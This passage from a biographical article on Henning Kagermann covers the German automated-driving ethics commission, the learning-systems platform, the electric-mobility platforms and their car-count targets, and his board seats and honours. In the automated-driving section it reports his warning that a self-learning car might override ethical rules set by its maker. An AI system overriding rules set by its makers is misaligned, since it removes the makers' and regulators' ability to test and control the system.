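Kagermann dealt with the same questions in more detail as a member of the federal ethics commission on automated driving. The transport ministry (BMVI) set it up in 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional court judge. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers and a theologian. They presented 20 rules on 20 June 2017 in BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017).

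According to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017), the commission held that the state can justify approving automated cars only if they cause fewer injuries than human drivers. Human life has priority, so a car should damage property before it hurts a person. If an accident is unavoidable, the software must not choose between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition. According to iMOVE Australia's summary, it must always be clear whether the human or the computer is driving, and the car must record this in case of a dispute over liability. The German cabinet later adopted an action plan to put the commission's results into practice, according to Traffic Technology Today.

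Kagermann led the working group on responsibility for software and infrastructure, which dealt with systems that keep developing after they leave the factory. He explained the problem to the Ethics Council the day after the commission presented its rules.

A manufacturer can train a neural network on data from its whole fleet, test it and install the same network in every car of that type. Engineers can retrain and retest it every few years, much as German cars already go for regular inspections. A self-learning car would instead keep changing its network on the road. It might learn its owner's daily route better than any central system could, but soon no two cars would have the same network, and the tests would no longer apply to any of them. Kagermann warned that the car might one day even override ethical rules programmed by its maker.

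He therefore advised against self-learning systems for the time being. In his slides, he limited this advice to safety-critical functions, which is more sensible, since a vacuum cleaner can safely learn the layout of a living room. The commission's rule was slightly more permissive, allowing self-learning systems if they met the safety requirements for controlling a vehicle and did not undermine the other rules. Kagermann's expert group had been less careful a few months earlier. It wrote that autonomous systems must correct and extend their knowledge throughout their service life, but did not distinguish central retraining from learning on the road.

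Kagermann acknowledged that engineers could not yet make neural networks explain their conclusions or guarantee how reliable they were, and that too much training on the same data could make the networks worse at handling new situations. The lack of a reliability guarantee affected the commission's main condition. If the public would accept driverless cars only once they were significantly safer, he said, people would want to know what "significant" meant, and he could not give them a figure.

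Kagermann expected liability to pass between the car's owner and the system, depending on which of them was driving, with a recorder to show which it was. Another speaker that day, the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, wanted a slower move to autonomous driving. In his abstract in the Deutscher Ethikrat's conference programme, he argued that drivers of private cars should keep the final responsibility. He could imagine fully autonomous traffic only after several decades, and then probably only as a form of public transport. Kagermann also hoped for shared robot taxis, and thought a city with only driverless cars would be fairly simple to manage. He expected the most difficulty in the years when people and computers drove on the same streets.

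He preferred to settle such questions case by case. He wanted experts to weigh each use's benefit to individuals and society against its risk, and then to approve or reject that use rather than the technology as a whole. He opposed predictions about the world in twenty years. He said that he had never looked more than five years ahead, and that he still laughed at how often he had been wrong. His slides mention the longer-term fear of a superhuman intelligence that improves itself, but only as an open question, alongside job losses and unequal access. His answer to all of these fears was to leave final control with humans.

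### From the expert group to the Plattform Lernende Systeme

The expert group had asked the government to make autonomous systems one of its "future projects", a status Industrie 4.0 already had. Kagermann and Fraunhofer president Reimund Neugebauer handed the final report to Merkel and research minister Johanna Wanka at CeBIT in March 2017. According to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Autonomous Systems*, Wanka announced there that her ministry would launch a platform to speed up work in the field. The ministry founded the Plattform Lernende Systeme ("platform for learning systems") later that year. The platform's *Zukunftsfähig mit KI* (2020) credits the suggestion to the expert group and acatech. The new name shifted the emphasis from autonomous machines to the AI that makes them possible.

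Kagermann helped establish the platform but did not chair it. Its first chairs were Wanka and Spath, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Innovation boost through artificial intelligence*, although Kagermann was acatech's other president at the time. The research minister and one of acatech's presidents have shared the post since then. Anja Karliczek and Streibich held it in 2020, and Bettina Stark-Watzinger and Jan Wörner later. Research minister Dorothee Bär and acatech president Claudia Eckert took over in 2025 (Plattform Lernende Systeme, 2025).

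The platform still brings together about 200 experts. In June 2026 its steering committee discussed the government's new AI roadmap, which aims for AI to generate a tenth of Germany's economic output by 2030.

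## Transport platforms, honours and present roles

The goal of putting one million electric cars on German roads by 2020 was older than the platform Kagermann chaired to pursue it. According to H2 International, a trade magazine for the hydrogen industry, federal ministers Wolfgang Tiefensee (transport) and Sigmar Gabriel (environment) presented the goal in Berlin on 25 November 2008. It covered battery-only cars and plug-in hybrids, which have a combustion engine as well as a battery that drivers can charge from the mains.

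### The National Platform for Electric Mobility

In 2010 the government and industry founded the National Platform for Electric Mobility (NPE), and Kagermann became its chair that May. According to acatech's *Moderation of the German National Platform for Electric Mobility*, the goals for 2020 included making Germany a leading supplier of electric cars and a leading market for them. About 150 senior people from government, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society took part. An office at acatech in Berlin supported Kagermann and coordinated the platform's publications.

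The NPE could only advise the government, and Kagermann handed its progress reports to Chancellor Merkel. When she received the 2014 report, the government agreed to review its recommendations, according to the Bundesumweltministerium's *National Platform for Electric Mobility presents progress report 2014*. That September, the cabinet had already adopted an Electric Mobility Act that lets towns offer electric cars privileges such as free parking.

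*Zweiter Bericht der Nationalen Plattform Elektromobilität* set out the plan in three phases. Research and demonstration projects would prepare the market until 2014, sales and charging points would grow until 2017, and a mass market would begin by 2020. In May 2011 Kagermann spoke of a "calculable success story". In June 2012, however, he told reporters that Germany would reach only about half a million electric cars without additional incentives, according to *Germany might miss electric car target, official says* (2012).

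Agora Energiewende, a Berlin think tank, has published the official count of passenger cars from the Federal Motor Transport Authority.

| 1 January | Battery-electric | Plug-in hybrid | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 34,000 | 21,000 | 55,000 |
| 2018 | 54,000 | 44,000 | 98,000 |
| 2019 | 83,000 | 67,000 | 150,000 |
| 2020 | 137,000 | 102,000 | 239,000 |
| 2021 | 309,000 | 280,000 | 589,000 |
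| 2022 | 618,000 | 566,000 | 1,184,000 |

At the end of 2020, Germany had 589,000 electric cars, about 59 percent of the goal of one million. In its last report, in September 2018, the NPE had forecast that Germany would reach the million in 2022. For the end of 2017, acatech's *German National Platform for Electric Mobility presents Progress Report 2018* (2018) gives about 131,000 vehicles, compared with 98,000 in the official count. The gap probably arises mostly because the NPE added up all new registrations over the years, including those of cars that had since left the road or the country.

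acatech's announcement contains no explanation for the two-year delay. Kagermann called the million a useful benchmark for policymakers, but said it was more important to win over consumers with attractive cars, enough charging points, clean electricity and suitable rules. Amelang (2021), in *Germany to reach one million e-cars target this year*, put the delay down to sluggish demand.

A lack of public charging points does not explain the delay very well. The NPE estimated that a million vehicles would need 70,000 ordinary public charging points and 7,100 fast ones, or one for every 13 vehicles. At the end of 2017 Germany had about 12,500, or one for every 10 or 11 vehicles registered by then. Buyers may still have worried about gaps on some routes, and many had nowhere to charge at home. The NPE wanted the law on rented and jointly owned housing changed to make private charging points easier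 to install.

Kagermann's 2012 explanation, that there were too few incentives, fits the figures better. The government introduced a purchase bonus in 2016 and doubled its share on 8 July 2020. The number of electric cars rose by 89,000 in 2019 and by 350,000 in 2020. If the 2019 increase had been repeated, Germany would have finished 2020 with about 328,000 cars, fewer than even the half a million he had warned of. Stricter EU limits on the average emissions of new cars also contributed to the jump, because they took effect in 2020 and gave manufacturers a strong reason to sell electric cars.

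The government declared the goal reached in July 2021. In an official press release, Nationale Leitstelle (2021), the national centre for charging infrastructure, called the doubled bonus the decisive factor. Its count includes vans and buses and does not subtract vehicles deregistered since the start of the year. Passenger cars alone numbered roughly 940,000 by the same method. They had certainly passed one million by the end of the year, so a stricter count would change the date by a few months at most.

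The definition of an electric car makes more difference. Plug-in hybrids made up 46 percent of the million. According to a Bundestag paper from February 2021, a task force of the NPE's successor found that private owners drove their plug-in hybrids on electricity for only 43 percent of the distance on average, and users of company cars for 18 percent. Figures from the European Alternative Fuels Observatory suggest that the number of purely battery-electric cars reached a million only around the end of 2022.

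The NPE concluded in 2018 that Germany had become a leading supplier. German manufacturers had 53 percent of the electric car market in Western Europe and 16 percent in the United States, double their share of conventional cars there. They did much worse in China, the world's biggest market for electric cars, which the NPE attributed to state rules that favoured Chinese producers. The platform's members also included the industry it was judging.

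For *Greening the Car?*, Richter and Haas (2020) studied the platform through interviews at Volkswagen, Bosch, trade unions, consumer groups and the federal government. They describe a basic conflict between speeding up and slowing down the move to greener cars. Members fought over whether Germany should make its own battery cells, over the purchase bonus and its timing, and over charging. Richter and Haas thought change from within such a system unlikely. Sales rose after 2020, but much of the pressure came from EU law and public money, so the rise does not refute their view.

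### The wider mobility platform and its critics

On 19 September 2018, the day Kagermann presented the NPE's last report, the cabinet converted the NPE into the National Platform Future of Mobility (NPM). He stayed on as chair. Merkel had promised the change in May, when she said that the NPE "couldn't have been in better hands".

The new platform had to plan for transport as a whole. It was to find ways of making transport largely climate-neutral while keeping it affordable and protecting German companies and jobs. Six working groups divided up the subject:

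- climate protection
- engines and fuels
- digitalisation
- production and employment
- links between transport and the power grid
- technical standards

In January 2019 newspapers obtained a draft from the climate group that listed a motorway speed limit of 130 km/h and higher fuel taxes among the possible measures. Transport minister Andreas Scheuer, whose ministry was responsible for the platform, said such ideas went against all common sense. In March the business daily Handelsblatt reported that the commission was making no progress and that Kagermann was facing criticism. The members could not agree on how to close the whole gap to the government's 2030 climate target.

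Kagermann had led the NPE by bringing all sides together, and that method was harder to apply here. Carmakers, unions and environmental groups could all support more charging points, which the state would pay for. A speed limit or a fuel tax burdens drivers, and the minister had ruled out the speed limit before the group finished its work. A chair without the power to decide could do little about that, but the platform still had the most difficulty with the most disputed measures.

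It made more progress on electric cars. The NPM (2019) wrote that a strong home market of, for example, 7 to 10 million electric vehicles by 2030 would help German companies succeed abroad. A year earlier the NPE had expected electric vehicles to make up 10 to 15 percent of the market by 2030, which is about 5 to 7 million if it meant all the cars on the road. By August 2021 Scheuer was calling for 14 million. The official ambition had at least doubled in three years, which suggests the earlier figures were unreliable.

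The platform also had to consider how the shift to electric cars would affect jobs, because an electric motor has far fewer parts than a combustion engine and needs fewer people to build it. The NPE had expected employment to benefit until 2025 and then come under growing pressure, especially in engine and gearbox production. The NPM argued that Germany could keep the jobs if companies developed the key technologies in Germany and Europe and manufactured them there at competitive cost. Meeting that condition depended particularly on batteries, which German carmakers mostly bought from Asian suppliers. The NPM also wanted the affected workers to help plan the change.

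In February 2021 Kagermann told Handelsblatt he was pleased that the million would probably be reached that year. Franz Loogen, who led the climate group, predicted it for the middle of the year and was almost exactly right. In June the NPM published another report, on ways to increase climate protection in transport. The government later cited it in an answer to the Bundestag about heavy lorries' contribution to the climate goals.

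In August 2021, after a meeting with the car industry, the government said the NPM had made an essential contribution to the talks (Bundesregierung, *6. Spitzengespräch der Konzertierten Aktion Mobilität*, 2021). This praise was not independent, because the government had created the NPM, but the Bundestag answer shows that officials did use the platform's work. The NPM ended later that year with the parliamentary term, when Germany still had no general speed limit on its motorways.

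### Company boards

Throughout these years Kagermann also sat on company boards, which in the German companies meant the Supervisory Board.

| Company | Business | Kagermann's term |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Bank | banking | 2000–2018 |
| Munich Re | reinsurance | until 2019 |
| Nokia | telecommunications | 2007–2014 |
| Deutsche Post | post and logistics | 2009–2019 |
| Wipro | IT services, India | joined 2009 |
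| BMW | cars | 2010–2015 |
| Haniel | family-owned holding company | 2012–2016 |
| KUKA | industrial robots | joined 2017 |
| Mambu | banking software | joined 2018 |

Kagermann joined Nokia's board in 2007; Reuters reported his nomination that March. Some biographies give the date as 2000, possibly through confusion with his seat at Deutsche Bank.

Two of these seats overlapped with his work on electric cars. He was on BMW's board for roughly his first five years at the NPE, including 2012, when he said that Germany would miss its target without more incentives. Deutsche Post, where he stayed until 2019, bought the electric van maker StreetScooter in 2014. The overlap does not show that he favoured these companies, and his advice was defensible on its merits, since the bonus did raise sales. But as chair of the NPE, he was advising the government on subsidies while he had duties to companies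 that could benefit from them.

### Honours

In 2007, while he was still running SAP, Kagermann received a fellowship from Plattner's institute in Potsdam. The University of Magdeburg later gave him an honorary doctorate, probably the "Dr. Ing. E. h." (an honorary doctorate in engineering) listed after his physics degree in KUKA's 2018 CV of him.

HHL Leipzig Graduate School of Management, a private business school, awarded Kagermann a second honorary doctorate in 2017. According to E-3 Magazine's *Honorary doctorate for Prof. Kagermann* (2017), the school recognised his work in connecting science with business and his commitment to the sustainable use of digital technology. August-Wilhelm Scheer, a professor turned software entrepreneur, gave the speech honouring him. By then Kagermann also held the Federal Cross of Merit 1st Class, a German state decoration, which the magazine links to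 his services to digital innovation.

The Honda Prize is the most specific of these awards, because Kagermann received it for Industrie 4.0. The Honda Foundation in Japan has given the prize every year since 1980, and held the 2020 ceremony online on 17 November. acatech's *Henning Kagermann awarded Honda Prize for the strategic initiative Industrie 4.0* (2020) credits the term jointly to Kagermann, Wahlster and Lukas, though only Kagermann received the prize.

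acatech adds that the German programme prompted Japan to develop Society 5.0, its own plan for science and technology. That would make it one of the programme's larger effects abroad, but acatech had helped to create Industrie 4.0 and is not a neutral judge of its influence.

### Chair of the acatech Board of Trustees

Kagermann became chair of acatech's Board of Trustees (*Kuratorium*) in May 2018, when he handed over the presidency. The board, which had 21 members in 2024, consists of prominent people from science, industry, government and civil society. It meets every six months, mainly to help management set the academy's strategy. The two presidents and the Chief Administrative Officer run acatech, so Kagermann's role there is now advisory.

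acatech still named him as chair in its account of 2024, which it published in October 2025. Its undated profile page, *Henning Kagermann*, gave him the same title in March 2026. The academy he advises has continued to grow, and had 682 members and 216 employees in 2024. That year it moved its practical projects into a separate foundation, to draw a clearer line between carrying out such projects and giving scientific advice.

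It is unclear when Kagermann became Global Representative and Advisor of the Plattform Industrie 4.0. In September 2020 acatech said he had held the post since the platform's foundation in 2013, but the two ministries appointed him only in 2017. He may have done the work informally before then.
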